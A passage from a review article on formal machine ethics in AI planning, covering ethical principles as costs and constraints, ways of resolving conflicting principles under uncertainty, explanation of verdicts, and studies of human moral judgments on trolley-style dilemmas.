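Standard planning estimates didn't help much either. Benninger also ran the tests with a well-known estimate that ignores harm. In the third puzzle, the version that checks only complete plans had to check 1,778 of them with the estimate and 1,638 without it. When harm is ignored, the route over the cat looks like a good shortcut, and after the program rejects it, the same route with one extra wait looks almost as good.

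These measurements come from only four small puzzles. They also use the description with a separate action for each pair of neighbouring squares, which can let harmful plans pass. With Benninger's corrected description, translating a small example for the planner took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, and translating the harder puzzles would have taken hours.

### Ethical rules as action costs

Another approach builds ethical rules into the costs that a planner already tries to minimise. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a method from Jedwabny's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Montpellier. Jedwabny extended PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, with constructs for ethical rules. A rule has ethical features, such as dishonesty, which count for or against a plan, and the modeller ranks their importance. Jedwabny's program translates the rules into ordinary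 PDDL with action costs, which existing planners can handle.

Suppose a lie costs 10 and each minute of delay costs 1. The planner will choose an honest plan that takes eight minutes longer than a dishonest one, but it will lie to save twelve minutes. If honesty is always supposed to come before speed, a lie must cost more than the longest possible delay. Whether many minor violations can outweigh a serious one depends on the sizes of the costs, which a ranking alone doesn't specify.

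Finding the lowest-cost plan is also PSPACE-complete, so this approach doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty. Its advantage is that researchers have spent decades making planners fast on ordinary problems. A planner that minimises costs also returns the least bad plan whenever any plan reaches the goal, while do-no-harm or a ban on lying can reject every such plan.

Some of the Freiburg principles are also hard to express as costs. The planner adds up the cost of each action as it goes, but do-no-harm depends on what would have happened if the agent had left some actions out. A simple cost for each death would be closer to Benninger's rough count, which includes even harms the agent could not have avoided.

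### Rules drafted by a language model

Someone still has to write the rules, and they depend heavily on the situation. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco give the example of a self-driving car. If the passenger urgently needs a hospital, beneficence may justify an unauthorised shortcut, but on a leisure trip it may favour following the traffic rules. Their prototype, Principles2Plan, gives the first draft of such rules to a language model and leaves the decisions to a person:

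1. The user uploads the planning problem, describes the starting state and any assumptions, and names general principles, such as beneficence or privacy.
2. The language model drafts rules for this situation in plain English and explains why it proposed each one.
3. The user adds, removes or changes rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5.
4. The language model turns the rules into code in Jedwabny's extended language, which the user checks against the plain-English version.
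5. Jedwabny's method converts the code into action costs, and a classical planner called Fast Downward computes a plan.

The user then sees this plan next to the one that the same planner produces without the ethical rules.

In an earlier evaluation of the method, the generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity on Sentence-BERT, which compares the meanings of sentences, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model from January 2025, and current models would probably do better.

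A similarity score doesn't measure whether a rule is morally right, or even whether it recommends the right action rather than the opposite. "The robot should tell the family about the diagnosis" and "the robot should not tell the family about the diagnosis" are similar sentences with opposite consequences. Successful code generation doesn't guarantee that the code expresses the intended rule. Higher scores on either measure still wouldn't show whether the final plans are better, whether users notice mistakes in the draft, or whether editing it takes less work than writing the rules from scratch. Answering the last two questions would require a user study, preferably including domain experts who don't know PDDL. The prototype assumes that its users know PDDL, although Zhong and colleagues recognise that many of its intended users won't.

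Principles2Plan also makes it harder to compare principles. In the Freiburg system, "do-no-harm" refers to one formula that applies to every plan, whereas in Principles2Plan, "beneficence" stands for whatever rules the model drafts and the user accepts for a particular problem, with the user's ratings. Two people who enter the same principle for the same problem may therefore get different plans. To tell whether two principles really disagree, a researcher would have to save the edited rules and ratings for each principle and compare them along with the plans.

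## What can a system do when the principles disagree or the outcome is uncertain?

Applying several principles to one plan can produce conflicting verdicts, but a robot can carry out only one plan. It could stop and ask a person, as Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggested, but there isn't always time, so researchers have proposed ways to turn conflicting principles into a single decision. Most of the rules described so far also assume the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. Once the description contains probabilities, even a single principle needs a way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one.

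### Ranking the principles

The simplest method is to rank the principles by importance. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher et al., 2016) builds an ethical policy into the part of a program that selects plans. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro et al., 2025) describes the version of this policy for cases in which civil aviation rules conflict. It ranks four principles from most to least important: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. The program chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious.

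Suppose an unmanned aircraft with a failing engine can come down on a busy road, in a field of sheep or against an empty barn. It should choose the barn, because doing so would violate no principle more serious than the one against damaging the aircraft. Dennis and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical check of how a program can behave, to show that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The proof still holds if the agent wrongly believes that the barn is empty, so a verified agent may choose the barn and kill someone inside.

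The main objection to a fixed order is that it ignores the amount of harm. In this order, a bruise on one person's arm matters more than the death of the whole flock. A defender could reply that the modeller can split a principle by severity, ranking serious injuries above dead animals and bruises below them. The people affected can also easily inspect and approve a fixed order in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, doubt that such approval is enough, because asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that the system is correct. Verification does not guarantee this either, since it shows only that the agent follows its ranking, not that the ranking is right.

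Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, rank formulas about what happens over time, written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". For a care robot, "the patient is never in pain" might rank above "the patient eventually has the medicine". The comparison is lexicographic, meaning that the highest-ranked formulas on which two plans differ decide between them. Unlike the Freiburg principles, these formulas can take into account pain that ends before the plan does. But an unimportant formula near the top can override any number of important ones below it.

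### One principle as a constraint

A principle can also restrict an otherwise ordinary planner. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), look for a policy, which specifies an action for every state the agent might end up in. A fixed sequence of actions would not be enough, because the results of actions can depend on chance. Their program solves the problem

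maximise V^π subject to ρ(π),

where V^π measures how well the policy π performs the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. However much better a policy performs the task, it cannot make up for breaking the principle.

They tested this with three kinds of principle on a simulated self-driving car that chooses its route and speed. Under "divine command theory", the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Under "prima facie duties", the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance. Under "virtue ethics", the car may do only what a moral exemplar did in the same state. The "price of morality" is how much value the car loses compared with the best policy that ignores ethics, where value depends on driving time. The table shows this price for three journeys.

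| Principle and setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, low tolerance | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, high tolerance | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplar who drives cautiously | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplar who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

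On all three journeys, following the cautious exemplar reduces task performance by exactly as much as avoiding the longer list of forbidden states. The difference between the two theories had no effect because the designers used both to require the same behavior: staying within the speed limit and slowing down when there are many pedestrians.

Svegliato and colleagues use a constraint because they object to mixing ethics into the quantity that the planner maximises. Small changes to that quantity can change behaviour a great deal, and mixing puts moral and practical considerations on one scale. The objection also applies to rules turned into action costs. In a small study, seven experts in planning and robotics tried to make the car follow the same moral requirements, once with the constraint and once by changing the rewards. With the constraint, every policy met the requirements and was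 otherwise optimal. With changed rewards, most policies broke the requirements or were slower than necessary, and the work took 45 minutes on average instead of 24. The task favoured the constraint, though, because one requirement allowed a certain kind of fast driving "at most once in expectation", which a tolerance can express directly but a reward cannot.

The main weakness of a constraint is that there may be no policy that satisfies it. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise its developers to reconsider the design. When stakeholders disagree, they suggest requiring a policy to satisfy all of the stakeholders' principles. But each added principle can only shrink the set of acceptable policies, so this works only if at least one policy satisfies them all.

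### Weighing arguments and averaging verdicts

Baldi and colleagues give weights to the facts of a case, not to the principles. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. The risk to the patient's health has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it relies on. The argument from beneficence for giving the medicine therefore has a strength of 7, and the argument from autonomy for withholding it has a strength of 9.

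The program finds two consistent positions, one for each principle. It can also ignore a conflict between arguments if the user accepts a penalty. With a penalty of 7, it produces a third position that includes both principles. This position supports both giving and withholding the medicine, so a robot could not act on it. Baldi and colleagues interpret the difference between 9 and 7 as a slight recommendation to withhold the medicine, which a human may override.

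A system that gives weights only to facts still has to compare principles. The recommendation depends on placing a risk to health and the strength of a refusal on the same scale, and it would reverse if the risk were 10. The patient's reduced mental capacity counts towards the risk but does not reduce the weight of the refusal. Baldi and colleagues would reply that the program is meant to set out the conflict and leave the decision to a person.

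Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, average the principles' verdicts. Their simulated agents gather berries, and some have access to more than others. After each action, an agent checks whether total welfare, the position of the worst-off and equality have each improved, worsened or stayed the same. It adds the average of these three verdicts to the reward it learns from. Combining the principles led to slightly less inequality than following only the egalitarian principle, with a Gini index of 0.37 against 0.38. However, the worst-off agent did better under the egalitarian principle alone, with 3.23 berries against 2.81.

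Each signal records only the direction of a change, not its size, so tiny improvements on two principles can outweigh a disaster on the third. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative in which a negative signal from any principle makes the combined signal negative. This would prevent the problem, but even a small loss on one principle would then override any gains on the others.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

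Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, address conflicting theories and uncertain outcomes together using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Before deciding, the agent imagines each possible outcome and asks whether, looking back, the decision would have been a mistake given what it knew at the time.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates hypothetical retrospection with a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who takes the apple would look back on a missed chance of something far better. If they toss the coin and lose, they have nothing, but they can still defend the choice because a 50% chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple.

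The 2023 program chooses between single actions, and the 2025 version chooses between policies. The newer version describes a case as a multi-moral Markov decision process ⟨S, A, P, s₀, H, M, C, L⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and s₀ is the starting state. P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and H is the number of steps. M is a set of moral theories, C contains the considerations they use, such as utilities or duties, and L ranks the theories, with ties allowed.

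The program lists the possible histories of each policy, which are the sequences of events that could follow from it. For each history it creates an argument that the policy was right even though this history resulted. An argument for policy π with history h then attacks an argument for policy π′ with history h′ if, under some theory, the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did h′ violate the theory when h did not? For utilitarianism, did h turn out better than h′?
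2. Was π′ expected to violate the theory more than π? For utilitarianism, did π have the higher expected value?

The first question uses hindsight. The second protects a sensible decision that turned out badly through bad luck.

The non-acceptability of a policy is

N(π) = Σ P(h) · |X(π, h)|, for every possible history h of π,

where X(π, h) is the set of attacks on that argument. The program chooses the policy with the lowest value. The ranking can block attacks: an attack based on one theory fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack.

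Kolker and colleagues criticise expected utility for reducing every outcome to a single number, but when utilitarianism is the only theory, their own procedure always selects a policy with the highest expected value. No other policy can attack such a policy, because the answer to the second question is always no. Any policy with a lower expected value can be attacked, because at least one of its histories is worse than some history of the best policy.

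### The lost insulin

Their main example is a case by Jules Coleman that Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted for machine ethics. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and needs some urgently. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away.

If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. His chance of surviving both is 0.4² = 0.16, so at −10 per death, waiting is worth 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. If he takes Carla's insulin immediately, the possible outcomes are:

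| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected value of stealing is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, but an absolute duty not to steal forbids it.

Both histories in which Hal waits and dies are open to attack on utilitarian grounds, because stealing had the better expected value and could have left both people alive. Their combined probability is 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84. The history in which he waits and survives is safe from attack because nothing could have turned out better. Every history in which he steals is open to attack on grounds of duty, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. Kolker and colleagues give the values for equal ranking, and the other values follow from their rule for blocking attacks.

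| Ranking | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| Duty not to steal first | 0 | 1 | wait |
| Equal | 0.84 | 1 | wait |

The value of 1 counts each history of stealing once. The printed formula would give 3, because all three histories of waiting attack each history of stealing, but the choice is the same either way.

### Equal ranking can still favour the duty

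The 2023 paper reports a similar result for an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the library used their data.

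The table shows four of the tests by Kolker and colleagues, with expected values calculated from these probabilities.

| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing: 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing: 1; others find out: −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing: 1; others find out: −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| Passing: 1; a duty not to misuse data | 0.54 | 0.30 | ignore |

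When only utility counts, the program always chooses the action with the higher expected value. When the duty is added at equal rank, the program switches to ignoring the book, although the expected values are the same as in the first test. Recommending the book always breaks the duty, so all of its outcomes are open to attack. Ignoring the book is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7.

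In both examples, ranking the theories equally gives the same choice as following the duty alone. An option that is certain to break the duty scores at least 1 if another option respects it. With these two theories and two options, the option that respects the duty scores below 1 if it has any chance of an outcome as good as the other option's best. If Hal had only a 1% chance of surviving by waiting, waiting would score 0.99 and still be chosen. The importance of the duty makes no difference, so a rule against walking on Carla's lawn would have the same effect.

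Kolker and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that combining incompatible theories can lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions. They also discuss a common way to soften duties by forbidding an act only if its probability of breaking the duty exceeds a limit. This would help when a violation is unlikely, but Hal and the library would certainly break their duties. They point out that if the limit increased with the expected benefit, the duty could become a complicated form of utilitarianism.

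An equal ranking can also mean either that the stakeholders have no preference between the theories or that they are unsure which is right. The program treats these alike, and it cannot represent someone who is 70% confident in one theory and 30% in another. Ecoffet and Lehman's system, which Kolker and colleagues discuss in both papers, can represent this because it gives each theory a degree of credence. It then chooses actions by a vote among the theories. But a utilitarian theory, which gives each action a score, is difficult to compare with a duty that only permits or forbids.

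### A longer version of the insulin case

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues expanded the case to 200 minutes, in ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal now has a 60% chance of dying at each step, so his chance of surviving by waiting is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. He can walk to Carla's house, with a 20% chance of arrest, search for the insulin and leave money for it. Without her insulin, Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

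| Theories and ranking | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 ms |
| Carla first | wait | 0 | 44.7 ms |
| Hal first | steal | 0 | 44.0 ms |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 ms |
| Hal first, with a ban on stealing without compensation; Carla second | steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 | 57.7 ms |

Hal now steals even when the ban ranks equally with the other theories. Waiting has a non-acceptability close to 1, because he almost certainly dies, while stealing has 0.237. To break the ban, Hal has to survive the walk, avoid arrest and survive the search, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. The ban raises the non-acceptability of stealing by exactly this amount, from 0.109 to 0.237. The increase is small because Hal will probably die before he can break the ban. If the walk and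 the search were safer, the same plan would count as worse under the ban.

The 0.109 in the first row is more likely to come from outcomes in which Carla dies than from those in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway, which is the source Kolker and colleagues suggest. Carla's expected value under this plan is −1.10, which is a 0.11 chance of death at −10 per death. Kolker and colleagues' second question also seems to rule out their explanation, because no other plan gives Hal a better chance.

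The last row also seems to contain a mistake. The large sum covers the cost of the insulin 70% of the time, so 30% of the thefts still break the softer ban. This adds 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038 to the 0.109 from the first row, which gives the reported 0.147. But if Carla really ranked below Hal, the ranking would block the attacks on her behalf and leave only 0.038. The program probably ranked them equally in this run.

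A fixed order becomes very strict under uncertainty. If Carla ranks first, Hal must accept almost certain death because stealing would put her at risk, however small. The 2023 paper acknowledges the same problem with its classes of utility, in which a higher class takes priority however small the probabilities. For example, someone would have to give up a lifetime supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday. Kolker and colleagues leave the ranking to stakeholders, who can avoid the result in Hal's case by ranking him and Carla equally.

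The running times are short, but the problem is small, with only 286 combinations of state and time. The planner first discards any policy if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. In these five runs, that left eight policies to compare. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

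### Which methods always return a plan?

Svegliato and colleagues' constraint can leave the agent with no policy, just as the Asimovian principle permits nothing in the trolley cases. Rankings, averages and hypothetical retrospection select the best available option, so they always produce an answer if there is at least one option. Baldi and colleagues' method may or may not produce one. For example, if three arguments attack one another in a circle, the program may find no consistent position until the user agrees to ignore some of the attacks.

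A method that can return nothing is useful during design, because an empty result shows developers that their requirements conflict. It is less useful in a car already on the road, which has to act. In hypothetical retrospection, a lowest score above 0 also indicates a moral dilemma.

However, a score of 0 can be misleading. Kolker and colleagues also let users set a practical goal and a budget for reaching it. The budget stops the agent from doing good forever without reaching its goal, as an investment program would if it donated to charity until the company went bankrupt. In one run, the goal was for Hal to get the insulin, and the only moral theories were Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing. The program chose a plan that involved stealing and gave it a non-acceptability of 0. Every plan in which Hal never gets the insulin was over budget, so no plan that respected the ban remained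 to attack the chosen plan.

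## How are the verdicts explained, and do people judge as the principles do?

A verdict or score shows whether a plan passes, but not which features of the case decided it. When a principle is written as a formula, a program can find those features by working out which parts of the formula made it true or false. Users may find these reasons more convincing if they judge such cases the same way.

### Extracting reasons from a formula

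*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) added the ability to extract reasons for moral judgments to HERA. In its example, a trolley will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever, in which case it will kill person 2. Pulling the lever and refraining are each worth 0, each death is worth −1, and each survival is worth 1.

HERA's do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad. If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Refraining cannot have caused anything that didn't happen, so the principle comes down to two requirements:

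(the death is not caused, or it is not bad) and (the survival is not caused, or it is not bad).

One condition from each bracket is enough to make the formula true, which gives four combinations. Person 1's death is bad, so only two fit the case. The printed list contains errors in the two that don't fit. Lindner and Möllney derive three kinds of reason from the formula.

| Kind of reason | Definition | Reasons why refraining is permissible |
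|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | a smallest set of true conditions that together guarantee the verdict | the death is not caused and the survival is not caused; *or* the death is not caused and the survival is not bad |
| Necessary | a smallest condition whose failure would reverse the verdict | the death is not caused; *also* the survival is either not caused or not bad |
| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | a necessary reason whose conditions all appear in one sufficient reason | the death is not caused |

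Strictly, the first necessary reason is that the death is either not caused or not bad. Lindner and Möllney leave out "not bad" because the death is bad in this case, and suggesting that it might not be would sound strange. The third kind of reason, which they adapt from J. L. Mackie's theory of causes, gives the shortest explanation: refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

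Pulling the lever is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Together, these two facts are the one sufficient reason for the verdict, and each is necessary, since the verdict would change if either were false.

The shortest kind of explanation is not always available. If pulling the lever killed two people, each death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The verdict would then be overdetermined, as a harm can be. The same happens when double effect forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, because the push is bad in itself and also uses his death as a means. In such cases, the program must give one sufficient reason or a longer "either–or" statement.

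The extracted reasons describe the formula accurately, but they don't show the choices behind the description. As with letting Alice drown, replacing "does not pull" with "refrains" in the description would make refraining a cause of the death, reversing both the verdict and the explanation. A user who reads that refraining "does not cause" the death can't tell that this depends on the wording.

Lindner and Möllney also doubt that a principle always supplies the right kind of reason. They borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. "Visiting you does no harm" is a poor explanation, because the friend hopes to hear that the visitor cares. Explaining a verdict under double effect was also slow, taking several minutes on a desktop computer, because the program lists every minimal combination of conditions and their number can grow exponentially.

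### Letting the user propose another plan

People often want to know why a robot did one thing and not another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* answers such questions by building the other plan:

1. The user looks at the robot's plan, chooses an ethical principle and suggests a change.
2. The program adds the suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint.
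3. The original planner solves the constrained problem, and the program checks that the new plan would also work in the original one.
4. The program judges both plans by the chosen principle, extracts a reason for each verdict and combines the two reasons in one sentence.

The example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can exploit his affection by falsely telling him that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. Lying is labelled negative and begging neutral. If the robot plans to lie, a moderator can ask for a plan in which it begs. The program's explanation under the deontological principle is that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and the second is permissible because begging him is not bad.

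With these labels, the utilitarian and do-no-harm principles would permit both plans, because each plan ends with Frank healthy and nothing bad. The lie would make no difference under either principle unless the modeller also gave Frank's false belief a negative value.

The planner searches for a plan that fits the suggestion, not for the most ethical alternative, so without the lie it might choose a threat. The moderator can then make another suggestion, but only after noticing the problem.

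*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* also lets users suggest changes to a plan and receive contrastive explanations. It examines non-contrastive explanations, which give reasons for the robot's plan alone, and includes a user study.

The way a robot explains its decision can affect how much people blame it. Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision, either with certainty or with doubt. According to the summary in *Felix Lindner Publications*, participants who didn't already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same action when it expressed doubt. This may be a drawback of having a robot hesitate when its principles conflict, as has been suggested.

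### Action, intention and contact

To find out which distinctions people make, psychologists compare their judgments of cases that differ in only one respect. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles in this way:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by an omission.
- Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
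- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

The analysis covered 332 visitors to a website, who rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

One scenario appears in a pair for each principle. A man pulls a lever that drops someone off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Participants considered this:

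- 0.70 points less permissible than *not* pulling a lever that would stop the person from falling;
- 0.50 points less permissible than diverting the boxcar with a lever that, as a side effect, drops the person onto the side track;
- 1.07 points more permissible than pushing the person by hand.

The next table shows which Freiburg principles give different verdicts on the two cases in each pair. The verdicts follow from the definitions if the modeller represents these cases like the footbridge case, assigning −1 to pushing and 0 to pulling a lever.

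| | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | same | same | **different** |
| Utilitarian | same | same | same |
| Do-no-harm | **different** | same | same |
| Asimovian | same | same | same |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | **different** | **different** | same |
| Double effect | **different** | **different** | same |

No principle makes all three distinctions. Double effect comes close, but it forbids both pushing the person and dropping them with a lever, and because it only permits or forbids, it cannot treat one as worse than the other. The participants' distinctions were also much weaker than the principles', since half a point on a seven-point scale is far smaller than the difference between permissible and impermissible.

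Cushman and colleagues then asked participants to justify judgments that fitted the principles. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if the participant named a difference between the two cases that could explain the ratings.

| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Unsure how to justify the judgment | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

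Many people therefore distinguish means from side effects without being able to explain why. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, report a similar gap in a large web study of double effect. Designers who ask stakeholders to list their principles may never hear this distinction mentioned. A program that objects to a plan for using someone's death as a means might put into words a distinction its users already make, although they might not recognise it as their own.

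People could often name the contact principle but were reluctant to defend it. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". The −1 that the Freiburg description assigns to pushing makes the deontological principle agree with people's ratings, but it may therefore capture a reaction to physical contact that many of them would reject on reflection.

### The trolley cases in 42 countries

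*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study of how far people accept the verdicts themselves. It collected answers from 70,000 website visitors on the switch and footbridge cases, and on the loop case, in which the trolley goes onto a side track and hits a man whose body stops it before it can reach the five. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

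The verdict of double effect matches the majority view on the lever, but just over half of people rejected its verdict on the push. Utilitarianism's verdicts match the majority view in all three cases, though only narrowly on the bridge, and utilitarianism can't explain why support falls when the numbers of deaths stay the same.

Read literally, the Freiburg rule on means doesn't cover exogenous events, so it permits the diversion in the loop case. A version that did cover them could forbid it. The 72% for the loop case is between the figures for the other two cases, so it doesn't clearly favour either version.

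These percentages need careful interpretation. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men. They were asked what the man in the picture *should* do, not what he may do, so someone who thought both options were permissible still had to choose one.

### Experiments based on causal models

The Freiburg group tested whether HERA's models predict which dilemmas people find hard. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) compares three cases: the switch case, the overloaded boat, and a pregnancy in which doctors can save either the woman or her triplets. Utilitarianism requires saving the larger number in all three, but the Pareto principle requires this only in the boat case and permits either choice in the others. The group therefore predicted that people would find the boat case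 easier.

Sixty participants saw the cases in pairs and chose the harder decision in each, assuming that the aim was to save lives.

| Pair | Which was harder? |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 to 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 to 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 to 16 |

The results fit the prediction, but the boat case was the only one of the easier type, so something else about it could explain them. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. The study also measured difficulty, not permissibility, and people can agree that a decision is hard while disagreeing about what to do.

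Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, measured judgments of permissibility. They drew causal graphs and had a language model turn them into stories. Each story had eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it resulted from an action or an omission. In one story, an architect renovates a park and residents temporarily lose the use of it. In the versions where the harm is unavoidable, they would have lost it anyway because of construction ordered by the city.

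The 100 participants judged harm less permissible when it was used as a means than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable than when it was unavoidable. Avoidability had the larger effect, with an estimated difference of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for whether the harm was a means. Each principle captures only one of these influences, since do-no-harm depends on whether a harm is avoidable and do-no-instrumental-harm on whether it is a means.

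Fränken and colleagues report no credible difference between actions and omissions, although their figures show omissions judged slightly less permissible, the opposite of what was expected. They suggest that the scenarios may explain this, because the omission meant not stopping another person rather than not interfering with a runaway trolley. The harms were also mild, so the results may not carry over to life-and-death decisions.

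### Asking language models to apply a theory

Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, gave 16 language models 30 statements about everyday actions, such as handing in a lost wallet. Each model had to choose the theory that best applied (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), judge by that theory whether the action was acceptable, and briefly explain why. On average, 73.3% of the models agreed on the theory and 86.7% on whether the action was acceptable, though Migliarini and colleagues point out that agreement is not the same as correctness. For a freelancer who illegally downloads software to finish an urgent job, only 37.5% chose the most popular theory, but 93.75% judged the action unacceptable. A formal system computes its verdict from an action description, whereas each language model filled in unstated facts, interpreted the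 theory for itself and could choose a different theory from the other models, so a disagreement could come from any of these steps. Each model also wrote its own explanation, which might not match how it reached the verdict, while Lindner and Möllney's reasons come from the formula that produced the verdict. Newer language models may agree more often, but these differences in method would remain. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift language models' moral judgments by more than 30%. Such details can't affect a computed verdict unless the modeller includes them in the action description.

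### What agreement with people is worth

A principle could match people's judgments perfectly and still be wrong. People's judgments can depend on things that few would defend as morally relevant, such as physical contact. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* discusses experiments in which the order of the dilemmas affected people's judgments, whereas a formula gives the same verdict in any order. Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is harder to form new relationships. How easily people form relationships doesn't seem to bear on whether the man on the bridge may be pushed.

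Cushman and Young (2011) provide evidence that the differences between actions and omissions, and between means and side effects, affect how people represent events in general, and that moral judgments reflect these general patterns. If so, people's agreement with double effect may come more from how they understand causes and intentions than from any insight into ethics. The agreement would then be weaker evidence for double effect, though the principle could still be right, since a distinction can be morally important whatever its psychological origin.

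A principle can also match people's verdicts for the wrong reason, as the deontological principle may do when it forbids the push because of a label. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests for language models mostly check whether a model's answers match human judgments, and so may miss whether it can reason well about ethics.

People's judgments may still matter as evidence. Many philosophers test principles against judgments about cases and give more weight to judgments that people stand by after reflection. By that standard, Cushman and colleagues' study supports the distinction between acting and omitting better than the distinction between harming with and without physical contact, because most participants could explain the first and hardly any rejected it.

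There are also practical reasons. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed sacrifice in trolley cases seemed less trustworthy to others. If users react to robots the same way, a utilitarian care robot could lose their trust even if utilitarianism is correct. If Kuhnert and colleagues' result holds for more dilemmas, a robot could use conflicts between its principles to predict which decisions people will find difficult, and leave those decisions to them when there is time.
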